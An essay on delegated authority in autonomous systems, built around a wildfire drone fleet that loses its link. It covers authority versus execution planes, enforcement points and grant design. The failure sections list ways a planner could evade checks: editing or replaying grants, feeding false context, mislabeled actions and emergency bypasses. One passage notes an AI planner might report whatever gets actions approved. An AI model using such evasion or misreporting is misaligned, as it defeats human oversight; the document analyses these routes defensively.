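# Delegated Authority in Networked Autonomous Systems: Separating the Setting of Intentions from the Execution of Actions

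## Authority, rights and the two planes

Delegated authority is permission to act that one party gives another while still answering for the result. Networked autonomous systems, such as drone fleets, driverless trains, spacecraft and software agents, depend on it because the people responsible for these systems often cannot direct them when they have to act. A mountain may block the radio, a spacecraft may be too far away for a reply to arrive in time, or a choice may come up thousands of times a second, too often for a human to make it. Someone must therefore decide in advance what the machine may do, write the decision in a form the machine can apply, and settle what happens to the permission when contact fails.

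A common design separates the functions that decide what may happen from those that make it happen. Much of the vocabulary comes from computer networking and military doctrine, where people made similar distinctions for quite different reasons.

### The basic terms

A *node* is one acting unit in the network, such as a drone, a train, a switch or a software agent. A *right* is permission to take a kind of action under stated conditions, and a *grant* is the record that gives a node specified rights, with limits and an end. The *authority plane* consists of the functions that set goals and issue, change and recall grants. The *execution plane* consists of the functions that choose and carry out actions within those grants. *Link loss* is a node's loss of contact with the authority plane. The definition covers every cause because the node usually cannot distinguish between jamming, bad weather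 and a crashed server at headquarters.

The two planes are divided by function rather than by equipment, so one machine can hold both. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for software agents, lets a single process host both planes as long as the decision to allow an action, the instruction to perform it and the record of what happened remain separate objects. The separation matters because, in a system that keeps only the record, people can easily mistake a task that ran without error for one that somebody approved.

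### Able, permitted, answerable

That mistake confuses being able to act with having the right to act, and both differ from being accountable for the act. A train at a red signal is mechanically able to pass it but has no right to, and if it does, the railway is accountable, not the train. The same distinctions apply to software. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, distinguishes the authority to recommend a firewall change from the authority to deploy one, although a single program with one set of network connections might well be able to do both.

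Among people, ability, permission and accountability usually go together. A sensible employer does not give authority to someone without the skill to use it, or blame a clerk for a decision the clerk had no power to make. A drone, however, can have abilities and rights but cannot be held accountable, so a person or organisation must answer for what it does. In The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, the columnist Joey Gagnard divides military command into authority, responsibility and decision-making. He argues that a commander can hand control to a machine while keeping command, and that the commander remains fully responsible for the mission. This is one columnist's opinion and does not settle the law, but it puts a burden on the person who delegates. *Accountable partial understanding* describes this burden in detail, saying that accountable humans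 must decide beforehand which actions are reversible, which need review first and which nobody may delegate, then record those decisions as policy and revisit them.

When a node loses its link, it can still do almost everything it could do before, and whoever was answerable for its actions still is. But it is no longer clear whether the node has the right to act.

### Control and forwarding in networks

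Telephone engineers were early to separate the functions that direct traffic from those that carry it. *Software-Defined Networking* (2014), a survey, identifies AT&T's network control point, introduced to manage its telephone network, as probably the first attempt. Computer networks took longer to adopt the idea. A router both works out which way traffic should go and moves each packet along, and manufacturers built these two functions tightly together. *The Road to SDN*, by Feamster, Rexford and Zegura, describes how, in the early 2000s, this coupling made it very hard for network operators to track down configuration faults or predict the paths their traffic would take.

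One remedy was to separate control from forwarding and standardise how the two communicate. Yang, Dantu and colleagues (2004) describe this approach in *Forwarding and Control Element Separation (ForCES) Framework*. Control elements issue instructions and forwarding elements process packets as directed, through what they call a master-slave protocol. Software-defined networking (SDN) took the separation further by letting one control program direct many switches.

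OpenFlow, the best-known interface of this kind, leaves the switch little to decide. The controller fills a table with rules. Each rule has a pattern to match against packet headers, a list of actions such as "forward" or "drop", a set of counters and a priority. When a packet arrives, the switch finds the highest-priority rule that matches, performs that rule's actions and updates its counters. Suppose one rule forwards all traffic to a certain server and a higher-priority rule drops traffic from one suspect machine. A packet from that machine to that server matches both rules, and the switch drops it.

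The authority plane in this scheme includes the control plane, but it also covers setting policy and deciding whose instructions count, as well as installing and removing individual rules. *Software-Defined Network (SDN) Data Plane Security* (2018) describes a traditional division in which operators devise policies in a management plane, the control plane receives them for enforcement, and the data plane (another name for the forwarding plane) executes them. *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)*, by Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues (2015), adds that the control plane typically sends updates within milliseconds, while the management plane works over minutes, hours or days and is closer to human operators. In the framework that Yang and colleagues describe, separate managers decide which control element will direct which forwarding element before the two begin to communicate.

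Early critics noted that a controller housed separately from the switches can fail while they keep running. According to Feamster and colleagues, nobody at first explained clearly how the network would then continue to operate. They respond that the danger was not new, because manufacturers had already moved packet forwarding into hardware, so a router's control software could crash while forwarding continued. The precedent is real, but it does not establish what a switch should do without its controller. Haleplidis and colleagues acknowledge that the basic SDN model does not address the loss of the controller, and that when a switch cannot reach it, the affected traffic flow is unavailable until the connection returns. Their description best fits a switch that must consult the controller about each new flow, as switches did in Ethane, an early system at Stanford. Other controllers install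 broad rules in advance and seldom revise them, so their switches still have rules to apply if they lose contact with the controller.

The engineering is subject to a general limit, the CAP theorem, which Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 and Gilbert and Lynch later proved. As Haleplidis and colleagues summarise it, a distributed system cannot guarantee all at once that every node gives the same answer, that every request gets an answer, and that the system keeps working when the network between its parts breaks. When the network does break, the system must give up one of the first two guarantees. For rights, this means a node out of contact can either act on its last copy of the rules, which may be out of date, or wait, because no protocol can guarantee it both current rules and an immediate answer.

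### Command, control and execution in air-power doctrine

The United States Air Force long followed the principle of centralised control and decentralised execution. Mulgund, in *Evolving the Command and Control of Airpower*, traces centralised control to the Second World War and the worry that dividing air forces among separate chains of command would dilute their effect. Decentralised execution came later, to let units respond to local conditions.

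The formula assumed working communications. Hostage and Broadwell (2014), in *Resilient Command and Control*, pointed out that nobody had challenged American networks in Iraq, Afghanistan or Libya, and that a capable enemy would. An air component commander, the officer who directs all air operations in a theatre, might then lose contact with the units below. They proposed splitting the formula into centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution. Mulgund reports that Air Force Doctrine Publication 1 adopted this version in April 2021. Galey (2026), in *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment*, treats it as current doctrine but complains that practice lags behind.

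Centralised command means one officer holds the authority and responsibility to decide on, approve and direct operations, and defines the conditions under which others may act. Distributed control lets that officer pass planning and coordination to other headquarters or to airborne control aircraft. Decentralised execution means the crews decide how to do the job as the situation unfolds.

Control passes down to subordinates, but Hostage and Broadwell insist that command authority and command responsibility do not, even if units stay isolated for weeks. The commander may hand over control by an order, or a subordinate may assume it under a prearranged lost-communication procedure after a set time out of contact. The second method is in tension with any rule that silence should never add to a node's rights.

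Hostage and Broadwell also illustrate how a right differs from an ability. They imagine the leader of a group of strike aircraft who takes off with the authority to begin combat operations without further orders. They then put the same leader, in the same type of aircraft and with extra training, on a politically delicate mission. She may not begin the attack without an explicit order, whatever enemy forces appear, and may use deadly force only in defence. She is, if anything, better prepared for the second mission, but she has fewer rights on it because senior leaders kept them.

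Galey also distinguishes information from permission. During the Battle of Britain, the Royal Air Force linked radar stations, ground observers and control rooms so that everyone had the same picture of incoming raids, but local sector stations kept the decision to send up fighters. He wants the modern air force to share information just as widely and leave decisions with subordinates unless the risk is too high. His historical examples all favour his argument, and he speaks for himself, not for the service. Still, the distinction holds without the history. A headquarters can watch an engagement live without having to make the decisions, and a node does not gain any right by having an excellent view of events.

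### Where the comparison stops

The two traditions fit together well except in how they treat discretion. Networking provides limits exact enough for a machine to apply, and doctrine describes what the delegating party keeps.

A forwarding rule leaves no room for interpretation, because the switch only matches bits in a header. An order in military doctrine deliberately leaves a good deal of room. Mulgund describes "mission-type orders", which state the purpose of an operation and leave the method to the people carrying it out. He also describes "disciplined initiative", in which an officer may depart from the letter of an order to serve its intent when existing orders no longer fit the situation. This is tolerable because the officer shares the commander's training and understanding of the mission, and will have to answer for the choice afterwards.

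A firefighting drone needs some of the officer's discretion, because nobody can list in advance every tree line worth protecting. But the drone can't answer for its decisions as an officer can, so giving it the full scope of disciplined initiative would let it rewrite its own orders with no one on the spot to answer for the result. It is safer to give the drone latitude within limits it can't change, taking the latitude from doctrine and the fixed limits from networking. *Accountable partial understanding* draws the same line for software agents, which work within a policy that only humans write.

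The limits will never be quite as exact as the entries in a forwarding table. A condition such as "no person present" depends on a camera, the smoke in front of it and a confidence threshold that an engineer chose. Even a node that follows its grant exactly has to assess its surroundings before it can determine what the grant allows.

### A fire, seven drones and a broken link

Take a wildfire burning across several sectors of hillside. A fire authority sends a coordinator drone and six further drones under its direction, some of them carrying retardant, a chemical that slows burning. The authority issues one grant to the fleet:

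| Action | Where | Conditions | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Sectors A to D | None | 16:00 |
| Drop retardant | Sector B only | At most four loads in total; no person detected | 20 minutes after the last renewal |
| Any action | Sector E, a village | Closed to the fleet | – |

The right to drop is a lease, which lapses at a set time unless the authority plane renews it. The fire authority renews it every five minutes, and each renewal makes it valid for 20 minutes from that moment. The right to observe needs no renewal. Every action an aircraft takes must first pass through its enforcement point, a component that refuses any action the grant does not cover.

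The fire authority's people set the goal, issue the grant and can recall it, so they and their systems make up the authority plane. The execution plane is aboard the aircraft. It picks flight paths, divides the sectors among the drones and decides where in sector B a load will do the most good.

At 14:18 the fire authority renews the lease until 14:38. At 14:20 the link between the fleet and the fire authority fails, so the renewal due at 14:23 does not arrive. The seven aircraft can still exchange messages, their cameras work, and their tank levels are unchanged. The fire authority is still responsible for any load dropped at 14:30, although it can neither watch the drop nor stop it.

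Which of the fleet's actions may continue, and for how long? If the wind turns at 14:30 and drives the fire towards the village while aircraft carrying retardant are overhead and there is nobody to ask, may the coordinator add anything to what the grant allows?

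## How intention-setting and execution are kept apart

At 14:25, five minutes after the link failed, one of the drones is over sector B with a full tank of retardant. Its planner, the part of the execution plane that chooses actions, has picked a strip of hillside where a drop would slow the fire. The lease on dropping has 13 minutes left. The two planes are separate only if the wiring and software between the planner's computer and the tank's valve let the planner request a drop but not carry it out.

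### One request, from proposal to record

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a request path of this kind for software agents that issue refunds, deploy code or change cloud settings. The steps apply to the drone almost unchanged.

The planner first makes a proposal, which may be a sentence, a structured command or a message in a protocol. A proposal changes nothing in the outside world, so a bad one does no harm yet.

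A second component rewrites the proposal in a standard form. Fatmi's version has fields for the actor, the target system, the operation, the resource affected, the parameters, the "blast radius" (how far the effects could spread) and the context. It leaves out the planner's reasons, because a persuasive reason does not authorize an action. In one example, the sentence "Deploy the payments service to production" and two structured commands with different field names reduce to the same record. Without this step, a rule about deploying to "production" could miss a request to release to "prod". The component then computes a hash of the record, a short fingerprint that changes if any field changes.

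The standard form is only as reliable as its list of equivalents. Someone must have programmed the software to treat "release tank one over the north ridge" and "drop a load at this grid reference" as equivalent because both would put the same liquid on the same ground. Fatmi also concedes that rewriting a vague proposal cannot settle what it meant.

Next comes the comparison with the grants in force, which Fatmi writes as a function:

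*d* = *B*(*A*, *P*, *S*)

Here *A* is the action in standard form, *P* is the set of policies, *S* is the state of the system and *d* is the decision to permit, defer or deny. For the drone, *P* is the fire authority's grant, and *S* includes the time, the aircraft's position and the number of loads already dropped. The same three inputs must always give the same decision, so Fatmi advises against any network look-up during the comparison. Outside facts therefore have to be in *S* before the comparison starts. This restriction also suits a node that has no network connection.

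A denial is final. A deferral suspends the action until a person answers, new information arrives or a timer runs out. If a person approves the action, the approval only changes *S*, and the action goes through the comparison again, so human approval cannot bypass the check. If the check crashes or lacks a policy it needs, the action does not go ahead.

A permit is a signed token that contains the action's fingerprint and, optionally, an expiry time. The executor, here the controller that moves the valve, must refuse any command without a matching token. A token for a drop on one strip of hillside will therefore not open the valve over another.

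Finally, the system records the decision. Each entry holds a sequence number, the fingerprints of the action and the state, the policy version, the decision, the time and a hash of the previous entry. If anyone later deletes or changes an entry, the hashes no longer match, which reveals the tampering but doesn't prevent it. Investigators can also check whether an old action would pass under a new policy without rerunning the planner or carrying out the action.

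The world can still change after the permit is issued and before the valve opens. Fatmi accepts that closing this gap entirely would mean locking the state of the whole system. The state of a hillside can't be locked, so a permit that expires within a second or two reduces the risk that someone walks out of the trees in the meantime, but doesn't remove it.

### What each component may read and write

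This path protects nothing if the planner can write to the components that come after it. For the drone, a sensible division of access looks like this:

| Component | May read | May write | Must not write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire authority's systems | Logs and reports from the aircraft | Grants, renewals, recalls | Claims that a drop took place |
| Planner | Maps, camera images, tank levels, a copy of the grant | Proposals | Grants, permits, log entries, facts used in the check |
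| Enforcement point | Standard-form proposals, signed grants, its own clock and sensors | Decisions, permits, its load counter | New or wider grants |
| Valve controller | Permits | Valve position, reports of what the valve did | Permits |
| Log | Decisions and valve reports | New entries | Changes to old entries |

The planner is allowed to read the grant because it would otherwise waste time on proposals that are bound to fail. But this access also lets it search the rules for loopholes.

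The fire authority's own systems are limited, despite having the most power, because *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* forbids the plane that authorises work from asserting that the work has happened. Only evidence from the executing side can establish that. The executing side, in turn, must not widen its authority, silently drop an obligation or redefine success. If smoke closed sector B, a planner could not put its load on sector C and record the task as complete. It would have to go back to the authority plane, and keep the load while the link was down.

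### The principles behind the check

The idea of a component that every action must pass through is much older than software agents. In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data or another resource. He required any mechanism that implements it to run on every such attempt, to be tamper-proof, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely.

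On the drone, the first requirement means that every command to the valve passes through the enforcement point. The second means that the planner cannot access the enforcement point's memory, settings or keys. The third favours a short program that compares a position with a boundary and a time with a deadline. It is also a strong reason not to use a large AI model as the check, however accurate the model is about fires, because nobody can test all the ways it might respond.

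A related principle separates making a policy decision from enforcing it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses this division in its 2020 publication on zero trust architecture, SP 800-207, which assumes that a user or device should not be trusted just for being inside a network. A policy decision point decides whether to allow access, and a policy enforcement point in the path of the traffic opens or closes the connection. This lets an organisation change its policies centrally and enforce them at many points in the network.

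In an office network, the decision point and the enforcement point can be in different buildings. For the drone, a decision point at headquarters would be useless from 14:20 onwards, so the drone's enforcement point has to decide for itself, but only whether a given drop falls within the grant. The fire authority still decides what the grant should contain.

Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, divides the work further. One layer proposes an act, a second decides, a third issues the authorisation, an enforcement point verifies the authorisation, and the target system carries out the act. Goujon argues that no layer except the deciding one could then widen the permitted acts by itself, provided that intact components attest to the facts the deciding layer receives. The book, a preprint without peer review, calls this a reasoned heuristic and reports no measurements.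 It does claim one guarantee by construction, that every act the enforcement point lets through carries a verified authorisation. The guarantee assumes a correct enforcement point on every path, intact keys, and an executed act identical to the verified one, which together are most of what an engineer would have to get right.

### Three designs from 2026

Three proposals from 2026 put the boundary between the planes in rather different places.

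*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* puts the boundary where the authorising plane hands over to the executing plane, and uses separate records for the decision, the instruction and the result. The instruction, called a directive, specifies the chosen service, the limits on its use, the evidence required and the steps to take on failure. One example allows 3.5 seconds, 12,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) and no outside network access. The executing plane may choose between approved copies of a service. If it can't meet the directive's terms, it must request a new plan instead of departing from them.

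Fatmi puts the boundary at the moment of action and calls it the Action Authorization Boundary. Software can reason without restriction before that point, but no action can happen without a permit. The decision log doesn't record effects, so it can prove that the check allowed a drop but not that any retardant left the tank. If the valve stuck open and emptied two loads where the permit allowed one, Fatmi's log would still show a valid permit. A system built on the AOS records would also have a report of what the valve did, and could compare it with the directive.

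The third design, from *When Data Leaves Its Originating Jurisdiction, Who Controls It?* (Das, 2026), responds to the legal worry that when a company processes data from one country in another, different authorities may be able to demand access to it. The design lets a "Compute Plane" run anywhere, while an "Authority Plane" under separate control decides which results may have outside effects. A proposed transfer, or "Candidate Act", can first have an outside effect at the "Finality Sink", which might be the gateway through which data leaves a cloud provider. The sink lets the act through only after checking that the authorisation matches what is about to happen.

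Das stresses that the sink should mark a single-use authorisation as spent before the effect or in the same indivisible step, so that a crash and restart cannot allow it to be used twice. Similarly, if the drone opened the valve before updating its counter, a crash in between would leave the counter showing a load still to drop. If it updated the counter first, a crash could leave a load counted against the fleet even though that load never fell. The second error is the better one to risk when a limit is meant to protect people or streams.

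Of the three, Faramesh has the most evidence. Fatmi tested a prototype on one Apple M1 workstation. It took a median of 2.24 milliseconds to reach and record a decision, and 95 per cent of decisions took no more than 9.61 milliseconds. An aircraft flying at 40 metres a second would cover about 40 centimetres in 9.61 milliseconds, though a flight computer may well be slower than a workstation. All 200 tests that forced a timeout or triggered a kill switch ended in denial or deferral. When 64 parallel workers sent a million duplicate requests, no action ran twice.

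Fatmi also tried to get around the check. The prototype blocked all 10,000 direct calls to a tool, all 10,000 calls through a different software library, and all 10,000 attempts to reuse an old permit for a new action. It also blocked 50,000 attempts to act under an outdated policy. But Fatmi had equipped the executor in these tests to require permits. The results show that such an executor rejects commands without one, and provide little evidence about whether a company's real systems contain an older tool that doesn't check for permits.

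Fatmi's coverage figure is also hard to reconcile with the claim of complete mediation. Fatmi defines "coverage" as one minus the share of execution attempts in which an action ran without a valid permit, and reports 0.9993 for normal operation. Taken literally, this means an action ran without a valid permit in about seven of every 10,000 attempts. Fatmi attributes the shortfall to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests, so the measure may also have counted failed attempts. Either the definition or the claim needs correcting.

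The other two offer less to test. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* describes itself as an architecture proposal without a large-scale evaluation. It has a partial implementation, aos-core, but the accompanying statement labels the profile experimental and lists enforcement in the operating system's kernel and production-grade durability as unsupported or experimental. Das's document should be weighed as a design argument. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months at most and has no standing as an Internet standard.

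### Where the check must sit when the link fails

Fatmi writes that the check can run inside the agent's own software, in a separate process on the same machine, in a proxy between the agent and its tools, or in a remote service. Fatmi maintains that the choice affects speed and fault tolerance but not what the check authorises. When an agent loses contact with the check, its actions wait or fail.

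In the fire example, the location of the check would therefore determine whether drops can continue. If the check is at headquarters, all drops stop at 14:20, although the fire authority had agreed to them until 14:38. This prevents unauthorised drops, but it also makes the lease useless in the conditions the authority wrote it for. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* prohibits executing components from treating an unreachable control plane as permission to bypass it, so the drone cannot skip the check either. For drops to continue legitimately, the drone must carry the check on board.

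The check should run outside the planner. Fatmi notes that the version embedded in an agent's software depends on the integrity of the host, and the AOS proposal warns that a plug-in in the same process can alter memory or bypass the official interfaces. On the drone, the check should at least be a separate process that the planner has no permission to change. A small separate processor between the planner's computer and the valve controller would be better, because a fault that takes over the planner's operating system would not reach the check.

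The enforcement point also needs to verify grants without contacting the fire authority, and public-key signatures make this possible. The authority signs each grant with a private key that never leaves its control. The drone carries only the matching public key, which can verify signatures but cannot create them, so someone who took the drone apart could learn how it checks grants but could not forge one. The enforcement point also needs its own clock and load counter. If the planner could set the clock back, it could keep using the grant after the 14:38 deadline.

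Das proposes a similar arrangement to increase speed. The draft puts slow work, such as fetching policies, installing keys and synchronising lists of recalled permissions, on a "cold path" that runs in advance. Immediately before the effect, a "hot path" makes a few local comparisons and marks the authorisation as spent. Das wants to avoid a long-distance exchange for every action, but a system that does not need that exchange can also keep working when it becomes impossible. Das insists on a separate check for each action so that the preparation does not become blanket permission. Even so, at 14:25 the drone cannot check whether the fire authority changed its mind at 14:21.

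### How the separation fails

A policy does not constrain a planner that can edit it. A planner may gain that ability through a settings file that its account can write to, or through an administration tool included among an agent's tools. Signature checks detect a grant that the planner has altered, but not an old grant that it has reused. If yesterday's grant covered sectors A to D and its signature is still valid, the planner could substitute it for today's narrower one. The enforcement point must therefore record the latest version it has accepted and reject any earlier one.

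Feedback can also let a planner influence its own permissions, though more slowly. Fatmi lists an operating mode called auto-promotion, in which policy can move an action from "deny" to "permit". If the evidence for promotion came from the planner's reports of its good behaviour, the planner would help decide its own permissions without editing the policy file.

Shared credentials undo the separation even when the software looks well divided. If the planner and the program that signs grants run under one account with access to one private key, either can do the other's job, and the signature on a grant no longer shows which of them signed it. Fatmi recommends issuing the executor's credentials only after a permit, and only for the action it covers. The planner then has no credentials to misuse between requests. Putting the same secret key in all seven drones creates a similar problem, because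 losing one aircraft would compromise the whole fleet.

A bypass is a route to the effect that skips the check. Das lists some that engineers might overlook in data systems, including file exports, shared memory and storage replication, and requires them all to end at the same sink or an equivalent. The builders of a firefighting drone could have a stronger reason to add one. An aircraft that loses power may need to dump its load to stay in the air, so they might include an emergency release that works without a permit. If the planner can declare the emergency, it can drop retardant anywhere, including on the village. The release therefore needs a trigger outside the planner's control, such as a direct reading of motor power.

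A mislabeled action can also bypass the controls. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* applies its strict rules to actions with declared side effects and explicitly leaves undeclared ones for lower-level monitoring to catch. If a supplier described a pump self-test as harmless, the test could spray retardant without being counted as a drop.

The last failure is harder to see because nobody breaks anything. Suppose the coordinator has allotted this drone one of the fleet's four loads, so that it can keep count without asking the others. At 14:25 its enforcement point compares the proposal with the grant:

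| Condition in the grant | Value at 14:25 | Where the value comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop retardant | Drop one load | Planner's proposal | Pass |
| Sector B only | Inside sector B | Enforcement point's satellite receiver | Pass |
| Lease valid until 14:38 | 14:25 | Enforcement point's clock | Pass |
| One load allotted | None used | Enforcement point's counter | Pass |
| No person detected | "Clear" | Planner | Pass |

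The planner's image software misses a firefighter in the smoke, and the planner reports the area as "clear". The enforcement point issues a permit, the valve opens and the load falls on the firefighter. The planner supplied one wrong fact but did not alter the grant, steal a key or bypass the check. The log is intact, and replaying the decision produces the same permit every time because the record contains the same false "clear". Replay makes the mistake easier to study afterwards but does not prevent it.

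Fatmi's illustrative interface allows this problem because the caller sends a "context" field along with the proposed action. A real deployment could fill that field from a better source, but one that copied the sketch would let the planner supply the information used to approve its own requests. The planner could send wrong information without being malicious. A developer who tuned it for slow-burning fires might have set its detection threshold too high, and a planner built on an AI model might exceed its authorised scope by reporting whatever gets an action approved.

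Das suggests that the sink can reconstruct the important attributes of an act itself, which would avoid relying on the planner's claims. The drone already does this for position and time. To do the same for the presence of people, the enforcement point needs a detector that the planner cannot control, which adds weight and uses power.

Goujon makes the separation of powers depend on attested inputs, which come with proof of which component produced them and that it was intact. Signing the detector's output in this way would stop the planner from forging a "clear", but a working camera could still send a genuine "clear" that was mistaken. Das draws the same distinction for location, noting that cryptography can tie a decision to the evidence about where a computer is but cannot prove that the computer is there.

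A second evaluation is useful only if it can fail in different ways from the first. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* calls for independent evaluators where a service might inflate its own confidence scores, and cautions that two evaluations may not be independent if they use the same model and context. Two programs analyzing images from the same smoke-covered lens could easily miss the same firefighter. A thermal sensor with separate software is more likely to detect him, though hot ground may interfere with its readings.

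Any detector good enough for this job also makes Anderson's third requirement hard to meet, because software that recognises people in smoke cannot be made small enough to test completely, although the comparison of times and boundaries can. The best available compromise is to keep the detector separate from both the planner and the enforcement point, and have it send the enforcement point one of three answers: person, no person or unable to tell. The enforcement point should allow a drop only if the answer is "no person". The fire authority's grant is too loose, because its condition, "no person detected", is also met when the camera has stopped working. The grant should have required a working sensor to have found the ground clear within the last few seconds.

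## What a delegation contains and how it is passed down

The condition "no person detected" let a broken camera count as proof that the hillside was empty. The fire authority can fix that condition by rewording it, but its grant has larger gaps. The grant specifies actions, places, conditions and end times, and omits what the drops are for, what should make the fleet stop early, which choices a person must make, and whether the coordinator may share its rights with the other six aircraft.

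### The parts of a usable grant

A fuller grant of the right to drop retardant has nine parts:

| Part | In the fire grant | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Slow the fire in sector B | The fleet has rights and no job to use them on |
| Purpose | Keep the fire out of the village in sector E | The planner treats every burning strip as equally worth a load |
| Permitted actions | Observe; drop retardant | The planner infers its rights from the task, and may decide that lighting a backfire also slows the fire |
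| Place | Drops in sector B only | Retardant lands in a reservoir or on the village |
| Time | Until 20 minutes after the last renewal | The right outlasts the emergency that justified it |
| Budget | Four loads in total | Each drop is acceptable alone, and together they foul the stream |
| Conditions for stopping | A person or a crewed aircraft enters sector B | The fleet carries on until its time or its loads run out |
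| Conditions for asking | Any drop within 100 metres of the stream | The planner makes a choice that the fire authority wanted to make itself |
| Passing on | The coordinator may pass drops to the other six, who may not pass them further | Nobody can tell which aircraft hold the right |

The fleet can complete its task without achieving the purpose, even when the two seem to be the same. For example, it could place four good loads in sector B while the fire went round the end of the treated strip and reached the village. A planner that had only the task would record this as a success.

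A drone that loses its link can still obey a stopping condition if it can detect the event itself. When an asking condition applies, nobody can answer, so the fleet has to treat the unanswered question as a refusal. The fire authority should therefore base its stopping conditions on things the aircraft can measure, and use asking conditions only for drops it would rather forgo than let a machine decide. Too many questions also do harm while the link is up. Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, warn that people who must approve every action, whatever its consequences, end up granting broad authority so that they are interrupted less.

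Bucci and colleagues also count it as a failure if a cautious authority forbids passing on rights altogether, because a delegate who cannot hand over a small part of a right tends to share the whole credential. If the coordinator could not give drone 3 two loads and nothing else, its developers would be tempted to copy the coordinator's own key into drone 3.

The grant also needs a record of where it came from. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, each delegation identifies who gave it, who received it and which earlier delegation it descends from. Investigators who find retardant on the wrong slope can then trace the chain of delegations back to the person who issued the first one.

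Even a complete grant can fail in use. The threat model by Bucci and colleagues, a working draft of the standards group Decentralized Identity Foundation, sorts the failures of delegated authority into five modes: poor bounding, attestation, enforcement, authentication and interpretation. The nine parts in the table mostly deal with bounding. Attestation means keeping a verifiable record that ties an act to the permission behind it. The draft describes a system that signed the permission and the request separately, which let an attacker attach a different request to a valid permission. The designers fixed this by putting both under one signature.

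Enforcement fails when a system checks a right at the start of a session and never again. Authentication fails when an impostor acts under a delegate's name, and it misleads when a system treats proof of identity as proof that the actor still has permission. Interpretation fails when a delegate follows a valid instruction but the result isn't what the sender wanted, as when a friend sent for milk buys the wrong kind. The draft gives no figures on how often each failure occurs, so it works better as a checklist than as a ranking of dangers. A better-written grant can reduce failures of bounding and interpretation, but preventing the rest depends on the keys, the log and the enforcement point.

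### A window of control authority

A supervisor who delegates a job also decides how much of it to hand over. Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, calls the scope within which the subordinate may act a "window of control authority". A wider window leaves the supervisor less work. Miller wanted one person to be able to direct several unmanned military vehicles while busy with something else, and based the model on how people manage other people. The supervisor remains responsible for the outcome, has to know the subordinate's limitations, and can give loose guidance on one matter and detailed instructions on another.

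Miller distinguishes five things a supervisor can specify. A goal, such as keeping a village from burning, obliges the subordinate to achieve it by any available means or report that it can't. A plan obliges it to carry out the steps whatever the result. Constraints specify what it should avoid, and stipulations specify what it must include. A policy assigns values to different outcomes, so the subordinate can choose sensibly in circumstances the supervisor could not predict. In Miller's prototype for planning flights, an operator could produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections. The work was a proof of concept, and Miller acknowledges that nobody had yet rigorously tested whether it helped operators.

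Some of these duties need to be stricter for a node that can lose its link. "Any available means" would cover lighting a backfire, so a grant should never contain a goal without a list of permitted actions. Miller's subordinate must avoid forbidden states "if possible" and report when it can't, which suits a trusted colleague, but an enforcement point must refuse any action that would lead to one. Reporting also requires a working link. Without one, a drone that cannot do its task can only log the fact, keep its load and continue trying to make contact.

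Miller's work on policy shows how instructions from several levels of command can combine, and why rights need a stricter method than priorities do. In a system that allocates battlefield communications, one rule might give requests for weather information an importance of 0.2, while a more specific rule gives 0.8 to weather requests made for a particular reconnaissance task. The software uses the first rule that matches, so the specific rules usually come first. It then compares the result with the policy of each higher commander. In Miller's example, the software replaces a junior commander's 0.9 with a superior's 0.5, then averages that with the 0.7 set at the next level up to get 0.6.

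Averaging a superior's value with a subordinate's does little harm to priorities, but it would let the subordinate exceed a grant of rights. If the fire authority allowed four loads and the coordinator wanted eight, the average would be six, and the coordinator would have gained two loads by asking for them. Miller also lets the superior's value cap the subordinate's, which is the only acceptable option for rights.

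### Commander's intent, and an objection

The purpose in a mission-type order is usually called *commander's intent*, a short statement of what an operation is for and how things should stand when it ends. Subordinates use it to make choices that the commander did not foresee.

In *Designing for Doctrine*, Enloe, a US Air Force engineer writing in a personal capacity, wants swarms of unmanned aircraft to accept orders of this sort. Enloe contrasts them with the drones in a light show, whose every step is directed by a central computer. The swarm would instead borrow from a model of flocking birds. Each aircraft avoids collisions, regulates its own velocity and stays close to its neighbours, so the group can keep flying without a controller. A drone's designer also has to specify everything a trained person would take for granted. Nobody has to tell a pilot, Enloe remarks, not to hit the aircraft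 in front.

The flocking rules are a sensible way to handle a lost link, though the essay reports no tests of them. They do not help a drone decide which of two farms to protect. To decide that, it must interpret the operation's purpose, which raises the main objection to separating the two planes. If the coordinator works out for itself what "keep the fire out of the village" requires, it is deciding what the fleet should try to do, which was supposed to be the authority plane's job.

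The usual reply is that the planner may use a purpose to choose among permitted actions, but never to add to them. Let *R* be the set of actions that the grant permits at a given moment, including waiting, and let *V*(*a*) be the planner's estimate of how well action *a* serves the purpose. The planner chooses the action in *R* with the highest *V*. If it interprets the purpose differently, *V* changes and its choice may change, but *R* stays the same. When every useful action is outside *R*, the planner must still choose the best action in *R*, which may be waiting.

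The objection is partly right, because the planes are not perfectly separate. A coordinator that sends its last load to the northern farm instead of the southern one has made a judgement about what matters, and the enforcement point will allow either choice. The fire authority can leave less to that judgement by ranking the farms in advance or drawing a smaller area, but it can't remove the judgement without going back to ordering every drop. The design can still guarantee that the coordinator's interpretation, however bad, will not give the fleet a new right.

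That guarantee depends on how the authority words the grant. If the permission reads "drop wherever necessary to protect the village", then *R* depends on the planner's view of what is necessary, and a new interpretation creates new rights. The grant must describe the permitted actions and places in terms that the enforcement point can check without consulting the purpose.

At 14:30 the wind turns, and the fire moves from sector B into sector C, which lies between sector B and the village. Aircraft with retardant are overhead, and the lease expires in eight minutes. A line of retardant along a track in sector C would probably hold the fire, but the grant allows drops only in sector B, so staying within its limits would now defeat its purpose.

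Under the reply just given, the coordinator is not allowed to drop in sector C. It can treat the edge of sector B to slow whatever is still feeding the fire, watch sector C, which the grant lets it observe, and keep calling the fire authority. If that is not enough, houses that a disobedient fleet would have saved may burn. A human officer with disciplined initiative might well have disobeyed.

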